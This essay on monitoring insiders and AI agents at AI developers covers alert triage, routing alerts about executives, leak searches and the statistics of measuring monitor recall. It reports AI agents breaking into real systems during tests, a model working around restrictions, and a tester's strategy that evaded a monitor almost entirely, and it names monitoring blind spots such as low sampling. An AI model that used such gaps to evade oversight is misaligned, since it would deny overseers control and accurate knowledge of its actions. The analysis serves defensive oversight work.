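The planted alerts would have to vary. If they all showed someone copying model weights, reviewers might get better at noticing theft but not at noticing a plan to take control of a government agency. The company should also reveal each test as soon as the reviewer decides, so that nobody starts investigating an innocent colleague. In the hospital study, radiologists learned from the software that a case was a test if they tried to file an abnormal report.

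### Reviewers who work with an AI assistant

Reviewing 2,000 alerts at 24 minutes each would take 100 reviewers a full working day. Security teams have the same problem and increasingly use AI to gather records, summarize them and suggest a verdict. In Crowley's survey of 444 security staff, 79% used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it a defined part of their team's work.

There is much less evidence on results than on adoption. SANS calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, even at ten minutes per alert. This shows why teams want help, but not how much time AI saves. *CORTEX* reports that earlier automated systems reduced workloads and missed few threats, but gives no figures. Such results also depend on how researchers define a miss. If they count only disagreements with past analysts, they will overlook any threat that both the software and the analysts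 missed.

Crowley warns that an analyst who trusts a bad tool is a greater risk than the tool itself. This warning is based on experience, not a measured error rate, but the study by Moosmann and colleagues makes it more plausible. If analysts often can't identify the cause of an alert themselves, they may accept a well-written but wrong explanation from a model.

Suppose an assistant wrongly recommends closing 10% of real cases, and an attentive reviewer would catch half of those errors. Together they would keep 95% of real cases. If the reviewer accepts every recommendation, they would keep only 90%, the same as the assistant alone. The difference may not show up in overall results because there are so few real cases.

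Too little trust in automated tools can also do harm. Target's tool could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but the security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most security centers avoid automating decisions because false alarms have made people wary of it.

A company can measure how much its reviewers depend on the assistant by having them decide on a random tenth of alerts before they see its recommendation. If they close 80% of those alerts but 98% of comparable alerts that the assistant has already recommended closing, they are probably deferring to it. For the remaining nine-tenths, the assistant could present the evidence for and against misuse, with links to the records, without a verdict.

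### One day's queue

Suppose the example company's detectors raise 2,000 alerts one day, half from the reviewing model and half from fixed rules and baselines. The ten reviewers have 80 working hours between them.

| Step | What remains | Staff hours | How a slow, quiet case could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alerts | 2,000 alerts | 0 | No single act crosses a threshold |
| Merge duplicates | 800 cases | 0 | A new act joins an old, closed case |
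| Compare with approvals | 380 cases | 0 | A vague approval seems to cover it |
| Rank | 160 cases, plus 20 random checks and 20 planted tests | 0 | More dramatic cases outrank it every day |
| First look, 12 minutes each | 40 cases | 40 | The person has a plausible explanation |
| Longer look, 45 minutes each | 13 to watch, 2 to investigate | 30 | Each act looks minor when reviewed alone |
| Second reviewer, 20 minutes each | 13 to watch, 2 to investigate | 5 | The watch ends before the next act |
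| Record reasons and correct detectors | The same | 5 | An exception hides similar acts in future |

In one of the two cases for investigation, an engineer loaded, without approval, an unreleased model that lacked its usual refusals. In the other, a contractor's account turned off part of its own logging. Both acts were serious and easy to check against a record.

Most days should produce no investigations, so two would make this an unusually bad day. If there were two every working day, the company would investigate about 500 cases a year, although perhaps two people a year seriously misuse its models. If each investigation took one person a week, the company would need ten full-time investigators in addition to the reviewers.

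Suppose a technical lead triggers one weak alert a week for 12 weeks. One week the lead asks how long the company keeps certain logs. Another week a training job runs slightly past its approved limit, and in a third the lead adds a colleague to the group that can use a restricted model. Each time, the software either finds a loosely worded approval or ranks the case below the 160 that reviewers will see.

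The random checks offer some protection. Reviewers read 20 of the 640 cases that the software has closed or ranked too low for review, so each weekly alert has about a 3% chance of selection. Over 12 weeks, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of these alerts is roughly one in three. That reviewer would probably see one minor act with a reasonable explanation and close the case.

Ranking people by the accumulated evidence about them would work better than ranking each day's cases separately. With a running probability like the one Chivers and colleagues proposed, the lead might reach the top of the list after four or five independent signs. The reviewer would then see all the acts together, including those that software or colleagues had already closed. The company could also let the software close a case automatically only if the approval names the exact job and has an end date.

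These changes help only if at least one of the lead's acts crosses a detector's threshold and raises an alert. Otherwise, the case never enters the reviewers' queue.

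## Deciding who runs the monitoring and who receives alerts about leaders

A case at the top of the reviewers' queue can still be closed without a proper investigation if it concerns the person in charge. Suppose a reviewer at the example company confirms the alert about the chief executive's 30 unapproved prompts to a model without its usual refusals, and passes it to the head of security. The head of security raises it with the chief executive at their weekly meeting, hears that the prompts were for a demonstration, and closes the case. Nobody has broken a rule, but the head of security, who reports to the chief executive, was the only person to judge the explanation.

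Leaders can also dismiss a warning because it is inconvenient. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 US House Democrats to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. This account is third-hand, and the warning was about models, not a leader's conduct. Executives would have an even stronger motive to dismiss a warning about themselves.

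### Who could stop an alert

Closing the case is only one of several ways to stop an alert about a leader.

| Power | Who usually holds it | Effect on an alert about a leader | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule or threshold | Security engineers | The act no longer raises an alert | A second approval from someone who doesn't report to the leader |
| Exempting an account | Administrators, at a manager's request | The software skips the leader's records | Every exemption expires, and the board receives the list |
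| Deleting a record | Administrators of the log storage | Investigators have nothing to check | A second copy that company staff can't alter |
| Closing a case | Reviewers and their managers | The alert leaves the queue | Two signatures, one from outside the company |
| Dismissing or moving a reviewer | Managers and the chief executive | The next reviewer learns to be lenient | The board has to agree |
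| Ending an outside monitor's access | Whoever signs the contract | Nobody outside sees the logs | A fixed term, with notice to the board |

Several people hold these powers, but at most companies they all ultimately answer to the chief executive, so requiring two of them to sign off adds little protection over requiring one. A company can check its arrangements by asking, for each row, whether anyone could take the step on the chief executive's word alone. It should ask the same about cutting the monitoring team's budget, since a leader can weaken the team that way without dismissing anyone.

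Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give the technical work of overseeing internal AI to dedicated teams and leave decisions to independent people. This division suits alerts about leaders because engineers can interpret the logs but are poorly placed to decide whether to suspend their own chief executive.

### Four places to send the alert

| Recipient | Independence from the chief executive | Technical knowledge | Speed | Risk of leaks |
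|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of security | Low | High | Hours | Low, except to the chief executive |
| Board committee | Medium | Usually low | Days, or hours if one director is on call | Medium |
| Outside monitor | Medium to high, depending on the contract | High | Hours to days | Medium |
| Regulator | High, unless officials are involved | Varies | Weeks | Medium to high |

A board can remove a chief executive, but it may depend on executives for information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She also said Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for the board's concerns. Her account is one side of a bitter dispute. Four directors removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors then lost their seats.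 A committee therefore needs its own access to the logs, and it can't assume that its formal powers will be enough.

Nobody should sit on the body that receives alerts about them. In May 2024, Altman announced that he would lead OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board.

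An outside monitor, such as METR, can have the skills to read transcripts and no career at the company to protect. But the company pays for the work or grants the access, and can stop doing so. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The monitor's contract should therefore let it take an unresolved case to a regulator without the company's permission.

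The company can't dismiss a regulator, but current reporting rules don't suit individual alerts. Delaney and colleagues want a developer to write a new risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Such a report could include the number of exempt accounts, but an alert might have to wait months for the next report. Few regulators have staff who could quickly interpret a training log. And if the chief executive were plotting a covert power grab with a head of state, an alert sent only to that government could warn the plotters.

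Speed matters because AI agents can do a lot in a day. Constantin reports that OpenAI replayed records of the Hugging Face breach through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That lead helps only if the person who receives the alert can act at night or on a weekend.

Sending an alert about a leader to two recipients makes it more likely that someone will act on it. Suppose a director and an outside monitor would each act on 70% of real alerts about the chief executive. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. If each has a 5% chance of leaking the alert, the chance of a leak rises to about 10%. A leak could warn a guilty leader or ruin an innocent one's reputation, so the company should use two recipients only for alerts about serious acts, such as copying model weights or turning off logs. For those acts, the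 higher chance of a response is probably worth the added risk.

The head of security should preserve the records in such a case but not decide it. Alerts about the head of security, the directors on the committee and anyone else who can change how alerts are routed should also go to people they can't overrule.

### One alert on a fixed route

The example company could handle the chief executive's 30 prompts as follows.

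| Time after the alert | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Software | Sends the same alert to the director on call and the outside monitor, and copies the records to storage that company staff can't alter |
| Within 4 hours | Outside monitor | Checks the account, device and model, and confirms that no approval exists |
| Within 24 hours | Director or monitor | Decides whether to suspend the account's access to such models; either can do so alone |
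| Within 3 days | Outside monitor | Tests innocent explanations against the records, then questions the chief executive |
| Within 7 days | Director and monitor | Close the case if both sign and attach a record that confirms the explanation |
| Day 8 | Software | Sends any case still open to the full committee and its own lawyers |

The chief executive says the prompts were for a demonstration to the board. The board's agenda lists the demonstration, and 24 of the 30 prompts match its script. The other six are questions about how a defense ministry approves software updates. The director wants to close the case because the demonstration was real, but the monitor refuses to sign.

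On day 6, a contracts manager provides an invitation to a meeting at the ministry whose agenda lists the same six questions. Because the contracts manager works for the chief executive, the monitor checks the mail server's logs and confirms that the invitation came from the ministry. Both then sign and record that the chief executive should have obtained approval.

If an alert about a leader misses its deadline, it goes to more people, whereas a case that everyone avoids in an ordinary queue may sit unresolved. The two signers could still be friends of the chief executive, so the company should rotate them and have someone outside the company choose the monitor's staff.

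The workload would be small. If each of the company's 20 leaders triggered such an alert once a quarter, there would be 80 a year. At six hours each, they would take 480 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year.

### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

Independent alert recipients protect a company from its leaders, but leaders can also use monitoring against their critics. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news article about the company's internal affairs appeared, the security team gave the text to the model, which could search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The model identified files or channels containing the published information and listed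 who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI caught anyone this way.

A company has a legitimate interest in finding someone who leaks trade secrets, but having access to a leaked document is very weak evidence of leaking it. If 300 people had access and one leaked the document, a person chosen at random from the access list would have a 1 in 300 chance of being the leaker. Narrowing the list to the people who discussed the document most could make the problem worse. If the document described a plan to weaken a safety test, the employees who had objected to the plan would move to the top of the list.

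The same search would find a whistleblower. Software can match a published sentence with a file, but the match can't show whether the person who disclosed it was selling secrets or reporting a crime.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

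The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to make its reasoning less visible to people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes an account in The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin reports that the team found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Greenblatt.

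OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company later called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has alleged a pattern of misconduct but has not published the details.

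In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the article and argue that it damaged their work on keeping models' reasoning visible. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and they write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They add that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with managers.

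The three have also given separate accounts of the dismissal. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said he was told, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI cited access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had delegated this access for recruiting, Wang later asked for it to be removed, and the IT department failed to remove it. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

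These accounts describe meetings and phone checks but don't mention the ChatGPT leak search or behavioral analytics, so there is no basis for attributing the dismissals to either.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone can break a written rule while doing work that managers encouraged. The 20 House members asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and requested answers by November 13.

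In an earlier case, the OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about the company's security after a major security incident. By his account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, human resources responded with an official warning, and the company later cited the memo as the reason it fired him instead of warning him again. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed. If his account is accurate, staff could reach the board but had reason to fear doing so.

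### Limits on the monitoring team

A company can reduce the danger to critics by writing down what the monitoring is for. The permitted purposes might include detecting unapproved training runs, theft of model weights and attempts to build secret loyalties. They should exclude finding out who signed a petition, spoke to a union or complained about a manager. A leak investigation should need separate approval from someone outside the chain of command of the executives the leak embarrassed.

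Reviewers also need monitoring, because they can read almost anyone's transcripts. Every search should carry a case number so that software can check the search against the case. If reviewers open 3,000 transcripts in a week and 2,985 belong to an open case, an auditor should ask about the other 15. The auditor should not report to the head of the monitoring team. Access to sensitive records should also end automatically, as Wang's account of the executive's mailbox illustrates. If the permission had expired when the recruiting work ended, nobody would have had to rely on the IT department to remove it.

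Employees also need a way to report what monitoring misses. OpenAI told Axios in 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (*OpenAI insiders' call*). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reports could go to a company's board or a government body through secure and possibly anonymous channels, but notes that this conflicts with protecting trade secrets. One compromise is to protect employees for sending a designated recipient a report and the evidence needed to support it, but not for copying large amounts of unrelated material.

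Employees who use an anonymous hotline lose their anonymity if the company's own software records who opened it. The monitoring system should therefore not record visits to reporting channels or contacts with regulators and lawyers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. The law mainly protects staff whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention seizing political power. An engineer in another role who noticed a covert power grab might have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report suspected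 lawbreaking.

People accused of misconduct need notice and a chance to appeal. The dismissed researchers mention a rumored allegation about a shared board-level memo. They say OpenAI never raised it with them, so they could not answer it. Investigators sometimes have to delay telling a suspect who might destroy evidence, and the company may need to suspend access at once. But before it punishes anyone, it should give them the allegation in writing, show them as much of the evidence as it safely can, and hear their reply. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. This would protect a wrongly accused critic and make a justified dismissal easier to defend.

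### Workplace privacy law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a lawful basis for monitoring, collect only the data it needs and tell staff about the monitoring. Consent is rarely a valid basis because employees can't easily refuse. The employer must assess the risks before it starts high-risk monitoring, and the regulation restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal. The EU's AI Act also bans software that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Some countries go further. In Germany, an elected works council generally has a say before a company introduces software that can monitor staff.

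The United Kingdom kept most of these data protection rules after leaving the EU. Its Information Commissioner advises employers to choose the least intrusive method that works and to monitor secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. A 2025 law loosened the limits on automated decisions, but people can still contest significant ones and ask for a human to intervene.

California's privacy law has covered employees of larger companies since 2023. Those companies must tell staff what data they collect and let them ask to see, correct or delete it, with exceptions. Additional rules on automated employment decisions, including dismissals, apply from January 1, 2027. A separate law restricts employers' requests for access to personal social media, which it defines to include text messages, but exempts material the employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct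 investigation.

A chief executive who suspects an investigation could use their privacy rights to request a copy of the company's records about them, and the reply might reveal the case. UK law lets an organization withhold data if releasing it would be likely to prejudice the detection of a crime. The director and outside monitor should handle any such request, because the company's privacy staff normally report to the person making it.

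## Testing how often the system misses a real case

In most months, the example company's reviewers will find no covert power grab. They would get the same result whether nobody was attempting one or the monitoring couldn't recognize one.

Suppose serious misuse happens at random, twice a year on average. A system with 90% recall would catch nobody in about 17% of years, and one with 10% recall would catch nobody in about 82%. A year with no catches is therefore a reason to doubt the monitoring. If the average is only once in ten years, the figures are 91% and 99%, so a year with no catches is almost no evidence either way.

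Anthropic's contractor traffic produced no alerts for 11 months because a setting had stopped the flags from being recorded. A later scan of the stored conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and the company found no worrying misuse in the rest, but nobody could have known that from the empty alert queue.

A company can detect this kind of failure by sending a harmless test record through every log each day and checking that it raises an alert. Estimating how many subtle cases the system misses is much harder.

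### The rule of three

The miss rate is the share of real cases that the system fails to catch, or 1 minus recall. If the miss rate is p and the test cases are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

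p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a company that inserts 30 invented cases and catches them all could still have a miss rate of nearly 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). If the rate were higher than that, a perfect score would occur less than one time in 20. One miss among the 30 raises this upper limit to 15%. To lower it to 1%, the company would have to catch 300 cases without a miss.

The rule also applies to a random sample of records that the software did not flag, where p is the share of records that are bad. If reviewers find no bad records in 3,000 chosen from a million, up to 0.1% of the million, or about 1,000 records, could still be bad.

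The table compares four ways to look for misses, assuming a perfect result each time.

| Method | Perfect result | What it still allows at 95% confidence | Cases it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying known incidents | Catches 4 of 4 | A miss rate of 53% | Incidents nobody has discovered |
| Inserting invented cases | Catches 30 of 30 | A miss rate of 9.5% | Plans the testers didn't think of |
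| Auditing unflagged records | Nothing bad in 3,000 of a million | About 1,000 bad records | Acts that left no record |
| Checking staff reports | Had flagged 12 of 12 | A miss rate of 22% | Misuse that colleagues don't notice |

These limits apply only to cases like the ones tested. Thirty versions of one story are closer to one case than to 30. Running 20 cases three times each produces 60 results from only 20 cases.

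### Replaying known incidents

A company can run the stored records of a past incident through its current monitors. In September 2026, Anthropic did this for three of the four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its existing offline monitor for agents would have flagged two of the three. With only three cases, the monitor's true recall for such incidents could be as low as 14%. Monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents caught the behavior reliably, but this is weaker evidence about future incidents because the designers knew what to look for.

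A replay should also test whether the company can find the right records. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The fourth incident was in transcripts the company had not included, so even a perfect monitor would have missed it. The later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again, but this does not show how many others it may have missed.

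OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another kind of replay. The company had paused internal access to a model after the model worked around restrictions. It then recreated a small set of those situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It notes that a model may not repeat the action when the situation is recreated, so the absence of an alert can mean there was nothing to catch.

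Nobody can rerun an employee's behavior this way, but the example company could create entries in its own log format that reproduce the change to Grok's prompt or the searches alleged in the OpenAI recording case. This would test whether the company notices those acts. It can't test for a covert power grab by the same method, because it has no past case to reproduce.

### What makes an inserted case realistic

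PRODIGAL's testers added invented misconduct to real employees' records, and an AI developer can do the same. A realistic case starts with a person's job and purpose. It should include the traces that person's actions would leave in transcripts, approvals, computing jobs and other records, surrounded by months of ordinary work. Some steps should leave no record, and the person should have a plausible explanation for the rest.

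People who don't tune the detectors should write the test cases. For each case of misuse, they should also write an innocent case that leaves nearly the same traces, to test whether reviewers can tell the two apart or just send both for investigation.

The best tests use the company's normal tools. A tester might ask the internal assistant for help or start an unapproved job on a harmless stand-in for a restricted model. Testers who only paste finished records into log storage can't find out if a tool records nothing or if the monitor rarely reads its logs. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic of which its monitor sampled only 0.2%.

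Suppose the example company carries out 30 invented cases and follows each one until a reviewer decides what to do.

| Stage | Cases left |
|---|---|
| Testers carry out the acts | 30 |
| The company logs and analyzes them | 28 |
| A detector flags them | 26 |
| Automated filters keep them | 23 |
| A reviewer sends them for investigation | 20 |

The detector flagged 26 of the 28 cases it received, or 93%. The whole system caught 20 of 30, or 67%, and its true recall could be as low as 50%. A company that published only the detector's result would make its monitoring look much better than it is.

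*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes public reporting on how often monitoring misses real cases. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. The closest published figure is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The company added five transcripts from an internal exercise to one day's traffic, and its second-stage filter forwarded four. Because the test had only five cases, the filter could be missing as many as two-thirds of such transcripts. The monitor had also flagged two real incidents in which a model deleted computing jobs by mistake, but the later stages did not bring them to researchers' attention.

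### The limits of the testers' imagination

Results also depend on who invents the cases. The table gives some of Anthropic's results for two versions of the monitor that reads both prompts and replies.

| Test | Earlier version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless or risky behavior | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
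| Invented transcripts of dangerous behavior | 92% | 100% |
| The best strategy that a METR tester devised | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version caught every invented transcript of dangerous behavior but only five of the seven real ones. Seven cases are too few to show that real behavior is harder to catch, but the two misses are a good reason not to rely on the 100% catch rate for invented transcripts. The METR tester's result is more worrying, because a determined attacker would look for the best available strategy rather than an average one. Testers who hadn't thought of that strategy could have honestly reported a high recall.

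The assessment explicitly excludes intentional misuse, so none of these figures measures how well Anthropic would catch a scheming employee. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring relies partly on secrecy, which is weaker protection against technical employees, who can read the unredacted assessment. Testers should therefore know as much about the monitoring as the insiders they imitate.

A company can widen the range of test cases by asking several groups to write them separately. Engineers may think of hidden training runs, while lawyers and policy staff may think of contracts and appointments. If the system keeps failing in new ways on a new group's cases, the earlier recall figure was too high. Even with many groups, the company can't be sure that it has covered every kind of case.

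### Auditing records that nobody flagged

A random audit can find kinds of misuse that nobody thought to test. The main difficulty is that serious misuse is very rare. In the earlier example, two people left traces in 100 of the year's 730 million sessions. To have a 95% chance of including even one of those 100, reviewers would have to read about 22 million sessions. At 200 per working day, that would take more than 400 years.

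Anthropic's four incidents show the same problem. The company wrote in August that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The incidents involved seven runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of those runs.

Auditing people is more practical. Suppose auditors closely examine a year of records for 100 of the 200 staff with the most dangerous access, chosen at random. If five of the 200 were misusing the models, there would be only about a 3% chance that the sample included none of them. A clean result would be good evidence that fewer than five are doing so, provided the auditors would recognize misuse. If they would recognize only half of it, the evidence would be much weaker. In the audit of 3,000 records, the same weakness would double the upper limit on bad records from 1,000 to 2,000.

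The company also has to report how many records the auditors read. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from settings in which one model monitored or scored another. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the models' scores, and they found few important misses. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the miss rate from the number of hours.

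### Comparing alerts with staff reports

When employees report suspicious activity, the company can check whether its software had already flagged each case. The share it had flagged is an estimate of recall, but only if the cases staff notice are as easy for software to detect as the cases they miss.

Suppose there are 100 cases of misuse, half obvious and half quiet. The software catches 90% of the obvious cases and 10% of the quiet ones, so its recall is 50%. Staff report 20 cases, all obvious, and the software had flagged 18 of them. Measuring recall against the staff reports gives 90%, nearly twice the true figure.

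OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this shows little if employees catch only obvious misbehavior. The comparison is still useful when employees report something the monitor missed, because it gives engineers a real miss to study. Staff should submit their reports before they learn whether an alert exists, and the company should record the time of each.

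### Why tests of junior staff say little about leaders

Suppose the example company inserts 40 cases and catches 35, or 88%. It catches 34 of the 36 cases that used engineers' accounts, but only one of the four that used executives' accounts. The overall figure doesn't show that recall is 25% for the people most able to attempt a covert power grab.

Detection and triage work differently for leaders than for engineers at nearly every stage, from the choice of baseline to who receives the alert. A test under an engineer's account can't show whether a director would respond on a Saturday to an alert about the chief executive, or whether the two would discuss it privately first.

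The board could give general approval for tests of leaders and let the outside monitor choose the dates. In one test, an administrator might receive a request, apparently from the chief executive's office, to exempt an account from logging. The company would learn whether the administrator refuses, complies or reports the request. The monitor should keep a sealed record of each test, so that it can clear the executive at once and nobody can later pass off real misconduct as a test.

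The company will never have many cases involving leaders. Even if it catches ten out of ten, its miss rate for leaders could be as high as 26%. It should publish that figure separately, because a larger average would hide it.

### Repeating the tests after each change

A recall figure can become wrong when the company changes the reviewing model, its instructions, an alert threshold or a filter, or when staff adopt new agents. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that it regularly updated its second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall.

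A small test can fail to detect a large drop in recall. If a change lowers recall from 95% to 85%, a test with 30 cases will still show two or fewer misses about 15% of the time, a result that would be normal for the old system. Running the same records through both versions helps because reviewers can examine every case on which the versions disagree.

Engineers will gradually adapt the system to any test set they see often. The company should therefore keep some cases hidden from them, replace those cases once they become known, and add new ones after each real incident. OpenAI concluded from its experience that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior.

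### Figures an outside judge should ask for

An outside judge could be a regulator, an assessor or a legislator. Legislators have already asked about delays. A letter to Anthropic published by US Representative Casar's office points out that the earliest incident the company had then disclosed went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

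*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report coverage, the share of invented attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. An outsider would need a few more figures to judge monitoring of insiders.

| Figure | Detail to ask for |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of activity analyzed, by tool and by seniority |
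| Recall of the whole system | The number and source of the test cases, and the lowest recall they allow at 95% confidence |
| Recall for leaders | The same details, reported separately |
| Random audits | How many unflagged records or people auditors examined, and what they found |
| Alerts per reviewer per day | The average, the busiest day and the minutes spent on each |
| Time to decision | The delay from act to alert and from alert to decision, including the slowest cases |
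| Exempt accounts | How many there are, who approved them and when each exemption ends |
| Date of the last full test | Every change to models, rules or filters since then |
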